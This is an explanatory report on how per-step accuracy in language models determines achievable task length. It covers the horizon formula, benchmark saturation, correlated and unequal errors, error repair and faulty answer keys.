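# Per-step accuracy, achievable task length and the illusion of diminishing returns

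## The question: is AI progress slowing, or only its scores on short tasks?

Companies increasingly use large language models, which are computer programs that write text, for work that takes many steps, such as repairing software or comparing offers from suppliers. A model's per-step accuracy is the probability that it carries out one step correctly. Its achievable task length is the number of steps it can complete before a mistake becomes likely. Because the probabilities of getting each step right multiply, a model with 99% per-step accuracy has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions can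 make AI progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete grows fast.

They were answering a worry about scaling, the practice of improving models by giving them more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Willison (2024) recommended an essay on the subject by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, and described a "new dominant narrative" that scaling was dead because no large laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years after OpenAI's GPT-4. People still disagree about this. In November 2026 Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported that Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI had concluded that scaling is hitting limits. Ten days later Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, took the opposite view, and added that the capabilities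 relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Some of this disagreement may come from what people choose to measure.

### Steps, accuracy and horizon length

A step is one unit of work in a task, such as looking up a number and adding it to a total. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books flights. For every flight in a list of search results, the assistant checks the timings, baggage allowance and airline reviews. It then applies any discounts and picks a flight by cost and travel time. In each step, the assistant retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what it has gathered so far.

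If the list holds twenty flights, three checks on each make sixty steps before the assistant reaches the discounts. Let *p* be the per-step accuracy and *ε* = 1 − *p* the per-step error rate. If every check succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all sixty right is *p*⁶⁰. That is about 55% when *p* is 99% and about 94% when *p* is 99.9%. The traveller would notice the difference between these two assistants at once, even though they are almost impossible to tell apart on any single check.

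The horizon length, *H*, measures how long a task can be for a given chance of success, rather than the chance of success at a given length. Sinha and colleagues define it as the first step at which the probability of a run without any mistake drops below a chosen threshold, which is 50% unless they specify another. A model with a per-step accuracy of 99% has a horizon of about 69 steps at the 50% threshold, but it can run for only ten steps if the chance of a flawless run must be at least 90%. The 50% convention follows METR, the organisation where Kinniment and colleagues work. METR's own "time horizon" measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, rather than in steps.

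### Planning and execution

The person who writes the flight checklist is planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and the person who works down the list is executing. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other, so a clerk who misreads the forty-third baggage allowance may still understand the checklist.

Models that solve hard problems can still fail at simple ones when the problems are long. Some researchers, including Shojaee and colleagues in a much-debated 2025 paper, took such failures as evidence about the limits of reasoning. Sinha and colleagues disagree, because the models in those tests followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong. They argue that the models had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. If they are right, a failure at step 200 may reflect a small error rate over a long task, and a lower error rate would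 postpone it.

Planning and execution are harder to separate in practical work. For example, if the cheapest flight sells out while an assistant is comparing options, the assistant has to plan again. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that in realistic tasks the number of actions, and the accuracy of each, can depend on the plan, and that several different plans may be correct. Separating execution from planning lets an experimenter study execution alone, but it doesn't show an employer how much of an agent's trouble on a real project comes from planning and how much from execution.

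### When a short test stops separating models

Most published measures of AI progress are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the best-known ones ask for a single short answer to each question. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests for this statistically, by checking whether the gap between the first and fifth best models is larger than chance variation in the scores would produce. The paper calls a benchmark saturated if the gap is no larger than that and the scores are close to the test's apparent ceiling. If the top models cluster well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, because a better model could still pull ahead. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined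 showed saturation.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, is a familiar example. Several leading models score above 90 on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score for them. Developers may also omit a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing score does not by itself prove that the test is saturated. Scores on such a test climb steeply over time and then flatten, which could mean that models have nearly stopped improving or that the test has no room left for higher scores. A chart of scores does not show clearly how fast the remaining errors are disappearing, which matters for tasks with many steps.

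### The same product as a case against language models

The multiplication first became prominent as an objection. In March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate on whether language models need sensory grounding to understand anything. One speaker, Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and then also chief AI scientist at Meta, claimed on one of his slides that autoregressive language models are doomed. An autoregressive model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, including its own earlier output.

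LeCun (2023) showed the slide again that July in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT. It depicted a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token selects a branch, and with some probability *e* that branch leaves the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows, however small *e* is. He judged this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposed systems that would search for a good answer before putting any of it into words.

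The concern predates LeCun's slide. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces it to work by Bengio and colleagues in 2015 on exposure bias. A model learns by continuing text that people wrote, but in use it must continue text that it wrote itself, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. LeCun's slide refers to a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, which *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) also cites as a more formal treatment of a view that researchers had until then argued informally.

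Hardly anyone disputes the algebra. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts it and says the dispute is over three assumptions: that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Fridman asked whether the many true statements in a model's training data might pull it back towards the truth. LeCun thought not, because people could write vastly more prompts than any training could cover. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that when he showed the slide again at New York University on 10 September 2025, the formula carried the words "assuming independence of errors".

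Recovery from errors is a harder objection for LeCun to answer. In the online discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one critic observed that a model which writes out its working can reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of a correct final answer rises as the text gets longer. In LeCun's picture, a text that contains an error followed by its correction has stayed within the tree of acceptable answers. Whether models do this often enough to matter is an empirical question that can't be settled with the formula.

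### The same product as a case for further progress

The day after that September talk, Sinha and colleagues, five researchers at Cambridge, Stuttgart and Tübingen, released their paper. They assumed that a model has a constant and independent chance of success at each step and does not correct itself, simplifications they described as similar to LeCun's. But they counted steps, whereas LeCun counted tokens, and a model may write dozens of tokens in one step. A 1% error rate per token therefore describes a very different model from a 1% error rate per step.

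Sinha and colleagues drew a conclusion from the product that was the opposite of LeCun's. A defender of LeCun in the same online discussion had conceded that better models would stay coherent for longer, but objected that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length. Sinha and colleagues would accept the arithmetic but disagree that doubling is a small gain. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends the horizon from about 69 steps to about 138. Halving the error rate again, to reach 99.75% accuracy, extends it to about 277. The accuracy gains shrink from half a percentage point to a quarter, which looks like slowing progress, but the horizon doubles each time.

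The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how hard it is to halve an error rate, which LeCun's defender called "a truly outstanding feat". If each halving takes far more resources than the last, doubling the achievable task length may not be worth it. But if the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, task length grows exponentially even while scores on short tasks rise slowly.

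The argument of 2025 comes down to four claims.

1. **Success on a long task is roughly the product of success on its steps.** Sinha and colleagues offered this as an illustration and not as a description of how models behave. It can err in either direction. A wrong baggage allowance does no harm if it belongs to a flight that nobody would have chosen, and then the product is too gloomy. If a model grows less accurate as the work goes on, a product based on its early accuracy is too hopeful.

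2. **Small gains near perfect accuracy therefore lengthen achievable tasks greatly.** Given the product, this is a matter of calculation, with the horizon at the 50% threshold equal to ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). The words "near perfect" carry weight. A model that improves from 50% to 60% per step still cannot expect to finish two steps. Sinha and colleagues place the sharp growth above roughly 80%.

3. **Short benchmarks hide this.** A score on single questions records the small gain and leaves out what the gain is worth over hundreds of steps. The claim needs a further premise, that a question on a short test resembles a step in a long task closely enough for accuracy on one to stand in for accuracy on the other. An examination question in law and the forty-third line of a flight comparison are not obviously alike.

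4. **The length of task a model can complete matters more for its economic value than its short-task score.** The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, puts this flatly: in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* as it appeared there, real-world value "often stems from" task length. The full paper is more careful. Its authors note that employers often pay people for their time, and conclude that *if* task length indicates economic value, further investment in computing power might be worth the cost even while short-task scores flatten. An employer who pays by the hour still wants the work done correctly, though, and an even chance of a flawless run may be worth little if someone must then check every step.

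## How accuracy per step sets the length of task: the calculation and its assumptions

Sinha and colleagues assume that accuracy per step, *p*, is constant, that steps are independent and that the model never recovers from a mistake. Under these assumptions, the formula for horizon length can be derived in four lines.

1. The model gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p*³, and *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ.
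2. At the horizon this probability has fallen to the chosen success rate *s*, so *p*ᴴ = *s*.
3. Taking logarithms of both sides brings the exponent down: *H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*).
4. Dividing by ln(*p*) gives *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

"ln" is the natural logarithm, which is negative for any number between 0 and 1, so the two minus signs cancel. Steps come in whole numbers, so the exact horizon is the formula's result rounded up. At 99% accuracy, a model has a 50.5% chance of finishing 68 steps without a mistake and a 49.98% chance of finishing 69.

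When the error rate *ε* is small, the horizon is easy to approximate. The logarithm of 1 − *ε* equals −*ε* − *ε*²/2 − *ε*³/3 and so on, and the terms after the first are negligible, so ln(*p*) ≈ −*ε*. The horizon at the 50% threshold is then about 0.693/*ε*, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, or roughly 70 divided by the error rate in per cent. The formula 0.693/*ε* overestimates the horizon by about 5% when accuracy is 90% and by about 0.5% when accuracy is 99%.

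| Per-step accuracy | Error rate | Horizon at 50% | Shortcut, 0.693/*ε* | Horizon at 90% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | about 7 | 6.9 | 1 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 69.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 6,931 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above and about ten times the horizon. The choice of threshold matters almost as much. Whatever the model's accuracy, requiring a 90% chance of a flawless run instead of 50% makes the achievable task 6.6 times shorter, and requiring 99% makes it 69 times shorter. A model that is right on 99.9% of steps can therefore take on 693 steps if a 50% chance of failure is acceptable, but only about ten if that chance must be no more than 1%.

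### What one more point of accuracy is worth

A one-percentage-point gain in per-step accuracy lengthens a model's horizon from 3.1 steps to 3.3 if it starts at 80%, but from 34 steps to 69 if it starts at 98%.

Sinha and colleagues quantify this by differentiating the formula. Near perfect accuracy, the slope of *H* against *p* is about 0.693/*ε*², so after the error rate halves, the next small gain in accuracy adds four times as much to *H*. This is partly offset because there is less accuracy left to gain, and a model at 99.5% cannot improve by another full point. If a tester reports error rates instead of accuracies, the acceleration disappears, because halving the error rate doubles the horizon at 98% accuracy just as it does at 99.98%. The result is surprising because people usually read test scores as accuracies, and "up from 98% to 99%" sounds like a small improvement while "half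 as many mistakes" does not, though both describe the same change.

The benefit of a longer horizon also depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so nine disks take 511 moves and ten take 1,023. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) multiply the per-step accuracies to compare this puzzle with others whose solutions grow more slowly. A model with a horizon of 693 moves can solve the puzzle with nine disks. Halving its error rate extends the horizon to 1,386 moves, which is enough for only one more disk. If the task were processing invoices, and each invoice added the same number of steps, the same improvement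 would double the number of invoices the model could process.

### Hyperbolic in accuracy, exponential only over time

Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that small gains in accuracy compound into "exponential improvements" in task length, but in the body of the paper they write that horizon length grows "hyperbolically" with accuracy. "Hyperbolically" is correct, because *H* is roughly a constant divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% multiplies *H* by 1.06, while raising it from 98% to 99% multiplies it by 2.01. If *H* grew exponentially in *p*, each extra point would multiply it by the same factor. Near 100% accuracy, *H* grows faster than any exponential, and at 100% it is infinite.

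"Exponential" refers to a separate claim about growth over time. METR had found that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every seven months, and Sinha and colleagues asked how per-step accuracy would have to change for a horizon to keep doubling. A horizon that starts at one step reaches *H* = 2ᵗ steps after *t* doubling periods, which requires an accuracy of *p* = 2^(−1/2ᵗ). The natural logarithm of this accuracy is −0.693/2ᵗ, and dividing −0.693 by it gives 2ᵗ, as required.

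| Doubling periods | Per-step accuracy | Gain in points | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 1 |
| 1 | 70.7% | 20.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 91.7% | 7.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 16 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 2.1 | 32 |
| 6 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 64 |
| 7 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 128 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.3 | 256 |

A flattening curve of short-task scores is therefore compatible with exponential growth in task length, but also with linear growth or a plateau. Suppose the error rate is 1%, 1/2%, 1/3% and 1/4% in four successive years. Accuracy improves by less each year, but the horizon grows by about 69 steps a year, from 69 to 138, 208 and 277. If the error rate instead falls towards a floor of 1/2%, perhaps because that share of the steps is ambiguous, the horizon levels off at 138 steps. Short-task scores flatten in much the same way in all three cases. The formula converts error rates into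 task lengths but does not predict how fast error rates will fall.

### The product without the assumptions

Multiplying probabilities does not in itself require the steps to be independent. It requires the right factors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance of getting through *N* steps without failing as

(1 − *λ*₁) × (1 − *λ*₂) × … × (1 − *λ*_N),

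where *λ*_t is the hazard rate at step *t*: the chance of failing there, given no failure so far. This is the chain rule of probability and it holds for any process whatever. The simple formula is the special case in which the hazard rate is the same at every step.

Most errors in this calculation come from substituting another number for the hazard rate. A tester may have measured accuracy on short questions, on the opening steps of a long task, or as an average over all steps, including those after a mistake. The error rate implied by any of these may differ from the chance of failing at step 80 after 79 correct steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make a related point about confidence in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. An agent can state the right probability of success at every step, yet the product of those probabilities can be wrong for the whole run. Their two-step counterexample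 shows that the product can be too high or too low.

If the error rate per step rises during a task, the model can complete far fewer steps reliably. For example, if a model errs 0.1% of the time on the first step and the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points with each later step, the chance of a flawless run drops below 50% at step 109, when the error rate is 1.2%. At a constant error rate of 0.1%, this 50% horizon would be 693 steps. A rising error rate also reduces the gain from improving accuracy. Halving the error rate on the first step, with the same rise per step, moves the horizon only from 109 steps to 114. Halving it at every step moves the horizon to about 158, a gain of 45%, compared with the 100% predicted by the simple formula.

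There are reasons to expect the error rate per step to climb with length in some tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with a single right answer. They argue that small errors in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each piece of earlier text receives, add up as the task gets longer and produce a wrong output once they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter model fits the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with deviations in some cases. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors on repetitive tasks accumulate faster than a constant error rate would predict. In its model, the correctness of each position in the output depends on that of the others. Lengthening the output therefore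 changes the accuracy at each position, so accuracy on a short output is a poor guide to accuracy on a long one.

### Steps of unequal difficulty

Even if the hazard rate does not rise steadily over a task, it may jump at a single hard step. For example, if a task has 99 routine steps, each with a 0.1% chance of error, and one hard step with a 30% chance, the model gets through the routine steps 90.6% of the time and the whole task 63% of the time. Halving the error rate on all 99 routine steps would raise the success rate for the whole task to 67%, while halving it on the hard step alone would raise it to 77%.

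A tester who averaged over the hundred steps of the original task would find an error rate of 0.4% and expect 67% success, slightly above the true 63%. A formula based on average accuracy overestimates success whenever independent steps differ in accuracy, because the product of their accuracies is largest, for a given average, when all are equal. The gap is small here, but it widens as the difficulty becomes concentrated in fewer steps. If the model always gets one step wrong and the other 99 right, its average accuracy is 99% and the formula gives a success rate of 37%, but every run fails.

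The argument about diminishing returns depends on small gains at nearly perfect steps, but in this example those gains help much less than one large gain at a step the model still does poorly. A model's score on a short benchmark of routine questions could rise from 99.9% to 99.95% with little effect on the work people want done.

Long tasks can also be more achievable if errors are concentrated in a few hard steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes a model with two error rates for text, one for a small number of "key tokens" that carry the long-range meaning and a far lower one for the rest. The chance of success then depends mainly on how the number of key tokens grows with length. Suppose a language model gets 2% of key tokens wrong and never makes an error on the others. If one token in ten is key, the chance of a mistake reaches 50% after about 340 tokens, compared with 34 if the 2%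 error rate applied to every token. If a text contains ten key tokens regardless of its length, the chance of success stays at 82%. The same applies to steps in a task. If a project has five difficult decisions and a lot of typing, doubling the typing adds little risk.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Difficulty also varies between tasks, which has the opposite effect to variation within them and makes the simple formula's prediction too low. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of all tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%. The simple formula gives a completion rate of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for 20-step tasks. But the model completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall.

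At a threshold of 50%, the formula gives a horizon of 13.5 steps, but the true success rate never falls to 50% at any length because the easy tasks keep it above that level. At a threshold of 80%, the formula predicts 4.4 steps, close to the observed 4.8. Testing the formula at a single threshold could therefore make it look either accurate or badly wrong.

In this example, the hazard rate, or the chance of failing at the next step, falls from 5% at the first step to 1.1% after 20 steps. By then, nine in ten of the runs still free of errors come from the easy half. The rate falls because most runs on hard tasks have already failed, while the model's accuracy on each task stays the same. A falling hazard rate in pooled data is therefore weak evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. The same problem arises in any attempt to fit a curve to METR's measurements.

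*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on the environments in which agents work, describes the same effect across sessions. When some sessions are good throughout and others bad, long chains succeed more often than the product of the average step accuracies implies, and as chains grow without limit, only the perfectly reliable sessions still succeed. On the chained tasks of *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded about twice as often as the product implies, partly because of this effect and partly because of how the benchmark grades chains.

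### Does correlation between errors shorten a run?

Errors can become correlated when tasks differ in difficulty, because a mistake at step 3 suggests that the task is hard and that step 4 may go wrong too. Two recent papers reach the opposite conclusion to the one above about the effect of correlation. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks fall faster than the independent product. Mannem and colleagues call the independent product an upper bound because, they say, positive correlation "can only reduce" success.

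If the accuracy of each step stays the same, more runs succeed when the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose a model attempts a two-step task a hundred times and makes ten mistakes at each step. If the mistakes are independent, about one run contains two of them, so about 19 runs fail and 81 succeed. If they are perfectly correlated, the same ten runs contain all 20 mistakes and 90 succeed. If they never coincide, 20 runs fail and 80 succeed. In general, the chance that both steps succeed is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step and *ρ* is the correlation coefficient between mistakes at the two steps, so the chance rises with *ρ*.

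In an appendix, Khanal and colleagues correctly show that positive correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but they wrongly conclude that it must lower the chance of no failures. More variance means more runs with many mistakes and also more runs with none. For two perfectly correlated steps, each with a 10% error rate, their upper bound on success is about 75%, but the true figure is 90%. They also write that correlation makes the chance of failure exponentially worse as the task gets longer. That is impossible if the error rate per step is fixed, because the chance that at least one step fails never exceeds the sum of the steps' separate chances of failure. A task of 100 steps, each with a 0.1% error rate, fails at most 10% of the time, however the errors are correlated.

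The observation behind the claim may still be sound. One of the ten models Khanal and colleagues tested, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted 33% success on long tasks and measured 22%. Correlated errors at the same per-step accuracy would have raised the figure above 33%, so something else must have lowered it, most likely harder steps. A typical short task asks the agent to correct a single indexing mistake in a program, and a long one asks it to add a login system to a web application. Another model, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before finishing even the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but an agent that fails at the first part has had little chance to be misled by earlier mistakes, so the very long tasks seem more likely to have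 been harder from the start.

Mannem and colleagues use "correlation" more specifically, to mean that an error at one step makes the next step harder. Language models do show this rise in error rate under some conditions, as Sinha and colleagues found when they planted mistakes in a model's context. It doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, because a run with a mistake in it has already failed. Suppose a model gets the first step right 90% of the time, and gets the second right 90% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. The chance of two correct steps is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as if the first mistake had no effect on the second step. But the second step's average accuracy over all runs is now 86%, so multiplying the two steps' averages gives 77%, which underestimates the chance of a flawless run.

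So mistakes that make later mistakes more likely cannot reduce the chance of an error-free run, but they do lower the success rate when a run could have survived its first mistake. Mannem and colleagues' puzzles were of this kind, because they allowed twice the minimum number of moves, and a model could make a legal but wasteful move and still win. By contrast, an error rate that rises with the length of the run even without earlier mistakes, as in the example with a 109-step horizon, lowers the success rate under any definition of success. Mannem and colleagues mention that possibility too, and they are right to call a constant error rate optimistic in that case.

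Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that correlations between pairs of steps do not determine the success rate of a chain of three or more steps. In an artificial example, each of three steps fails in half of runs, and any two fail together in 26%, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. If the third step also fails whenever the other two do, all three fail in 26% of runs, exactly one fails in 72%, and none fails in 2%. Under independence, 12.5% of runs would have no failures, so the chain succeeds less often even though every pair of steps is positively correlated. Li also proves that dependence helps a chain that fails if any step fails, but that result requires a stronger condition called positive association, which this example violates.

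Li also explains that many engineers expect correlation to be harmful because it is harmful in systems with backups. If two inspectors each miss 10% of faults, they both miss a given fault 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 10% of the time if they have the same blind spots. A backup helps only when it fails at different times from the thing it backs up. In a chain of necessary steps, by contrast, it is best for all the failures to fall in the same run.

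Li measured the correlation between errors in a two-stage security system, in which a language model first sorted network traffic into types and then identified the kind of attack. The correlation averaged 0.30 across six models and two datasets, and was close to zero in one setting. Li compared pairs of stages run by the same model with pairs run by different models, and traced the remaining correlation to the inputs, some of which were hard to classify at both stages whichever model did it. Here too, unequal difficulty raises success above the product of the two stages' accuracies.

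### Recovery from mistakes

The assumption that one mistake ruins the run is the least realistic one for an agent that can run a test, see it fail and try again. Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect of repair. A run is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error that has not yet made it fail, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a chance *r* of being repaired, which makes it clean again; otherwise it stays contaminated. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

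A clean run lasts 33.3 steps on average before an error. Without repair, the error takes another 20 steps on average to become fatal, so the whole run averages about 53 steps. If a contaminated run instead has a 50% chance of repair at each step, repair is ten times as likely as failure. On average, only one error in eleven is then fatal, and each error lasts 1.8 steps before it is repaired or ends the run. A run therefore goes through an average of eleven rounds of 33.3 clean steps and 1.8 contaminated ones, or about 387 steps in all. The general formula for the average life is (*q* + *r* + *b*)/(*qb*), where *q* is the chance per step of an error in a clean run, and *r* and *b* are the chances per step that a contaminated run is repaired or fails.

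| Chance of repair per step | Average steps before failure | Steps until half of runs have failed | Runs surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 44 | 11% |
| 5% | 87 | 63 | 31% |
| 25% | 220 | 153 | 64% |
| 50% | 387 | 268 | 77% |

The last column agrees with the figures from Wang and colleagues, in which survival at 100 steps rises from about 0.1 to about 0.6 as the chance of repair goes from 0 to 25%. For comparison, the simple formula with a 3% error rate gives a horizon of 23 steps and a 5% chance of reaching step 100 without a mistake. The error rate is the same in every row of the table, so a short test that counted mistakes would give all four agents the same score.

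Repair also increases the benefit of a lower error rate. Without repair, halving the error rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens the average life only from 53 steps to 87, because the 20 steps of grace after an error do not change. With a 50% chance of repair, the same improvement lengthens it from 387 steps to 753, close to the doubling in the simple formula. Sinha and colleagues' proportional rule can therefore still roughly hold when one of its assumptions fails, though the lengths the formula gives are less than a tenth of these averages with repair.

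It is less certain whether real agents repair their mistakes at anything like these rates. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 34 of them, the agents responded to the error, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but never fully removed it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover from errors. Wang and colleagues also cite figures from an earlier coding agent that often repaired its mistakes. Its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed.

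A system can also check each step and repeat it on failure, so that errors don't affect later steps. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, a model that succeeds at a step 90% of the time will succeed within three attempts 99.9% of the time, which raises its horizon from 7 steps to 693 (the first and third rows of the horizon table). *Grounded Scaling* adds the practical limit that if all steps share a fixed budget of attempts, a longer task leaves fewer for each step.

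Real checks let some errors through. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the chance of success in this case, without assuming that the steps are independent. If a check rejects an attempt with probability at most *ρ* (here not a correlation), a share of at most *α* of the accepted results are wrong, and the system allows *R* attempts at each step, the chance of completing *N* steps correctly is at least [(1 − *ρ*ᴿ)(1 − *α*)]ᴺ. In the paper's example, a system has 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each, half of all attempts are rejected, and two in every 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The run then succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average.

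More attempts shrink the term *ρ*ᴿ but do not change *α*. If the check accepted a wrong result 1% of the time, the guarantee for 100 steps could not rise above 37%, even with unlimited attempts. Accuracy still multiplies across steps in such a system, but the errors that count are now those the check misses, so the achievable task length depends on the combined accuracy of the model and its checker.

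### Which way the formula errs

If *p* is the average accuracy over every step of the runs in question, the formula can overestimate the achievable length only by a limited amount. The chance of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the chances at each step, so with a 1% average error rate, a run of 50 steps has at least an even chance of being flawless. The formula gives 69 steps for even odds, so unequal steps and correlated errors can lower the true length to 50 but no further. There is no limit on how far the formula can underestimate the length. Tasks of unequal difficulty, errors that cluster in a few runs, and especially the repair of errors can make the true length many times what the formula predicts.

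That protection disappears when *p* is measured elsewhere, such as on the first few steps of a task or a set of short questions. The dangerous assumption is then that the error rate is constant. The rate may climb as the run gets longer, or the task may contain steps much harder than any in the test, and the horizon can fall short of the prediction by any factor.

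## What a near-perfect score on a short benchmark can and cannot show

Most quoted accuracy figures come from short benchmarks, and Sinha and colleagues argue that these figures hide growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. This is partly because 99% and 99.9% look nearly the same on a chart, even though 99% accuracy means ten times as many mistakes.

*HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three leading models differ by at most three points on five of seven reasoning benchmarks. Near the top of the scale, a gap that small could still hide a large difference in reliability. For this reason, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of errors instead of accuracy. But counting errors helps only if the answer key is correct and the test has enough questions to catch rare mistakes.

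### How many questions it takes to see a rare error

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a benchmark correctly. A model with a 3% error rate would do this about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so with 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 3%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the rule of three: if none of *n* patients has a reaction and *n* is above 30, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

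If each question were a step, a 3% error rate would mean a horizon of only 23 steps. A model with a 100-step horizon has, by definition, an even chance of a perfect score on 100 questions, and a model with a 1,000-step horizon has a 93% chance. Nearly half the time, both models would get perfect scores. On 1,000 questions, the weaker model's chance of a perfect score falls to 0.1% and the stronger one's to 50%, so the test would usually separate them. A perfect score on *n* questions shows only that the horizon is at least about 0.23*n* steps, with 95% confidence. Showing a horizon of at least 1,000 steps with the same confidence takes about 4,300 questions without a mistake.

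After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned SingleEq, a set of simple arithmetic problems, it had 100 questions, and 22 of the 24 models they tested answered all of them correctly. The 22 included OpenAI's o1, whose average error rate across their text benchmarks was 0.75%, and Mistral Small, whose average was 11%. The two models may be equally good at simple arithmetic, but 100 questions are too few to tell.

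The usual error bars don't help here, because the standard formula gives a perfect score an error bar of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that these error bars work for tests with thousands of questions but fail on small, specialised ones.

Large tests can have the opposite problem if an analyst discards information they contain. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating their study of saturation, Akhtar and colleagues calculated each test's margin of error as if it had the square root of its number of questions. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as one of 100. If its best and fifth-best models made 10 and 100 mistakes, this method would place the gap within the margin of error, although chance would be very unlikely to produce it. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the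 same one of five saturation bands. Some tests they count as saturated may still be able to distinguish between models that rarely make mistakes.

### Errors in the answer key

One question in SVAMP, a set of school word problems, mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The answer key lists 2, so a model that answers 14 is marked wrong.

An answer key with many such faults keeps even a perfect model from scoring 100%. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, a model with a true accuracy of 99% scores about 94.1%, and one with 99.9% scores about 94.9%. Reporting error rates instead of accuracy no longer shows the true difference, because the weaker model appears to make only 1.17 times as many mistakes as the stronger one when it actually makes ten times as many.

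Vendrow and colleagues looked for such faults in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong. Where they found a fault, they corrected the key or removed the question. On SVAMP, the average model made 18.8 errors on 300 questions before this cleaning and 4.3 on 273 afterwards, so its error rate fell from 6.3% to 1.6% with no change in the model. Faulty questions also accounted for about half the apparent errors on GSM8K, a better-known set of school mathematics problems, but only a tenth of those on a test of pronouns. The method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the key, so some faults probably remain.

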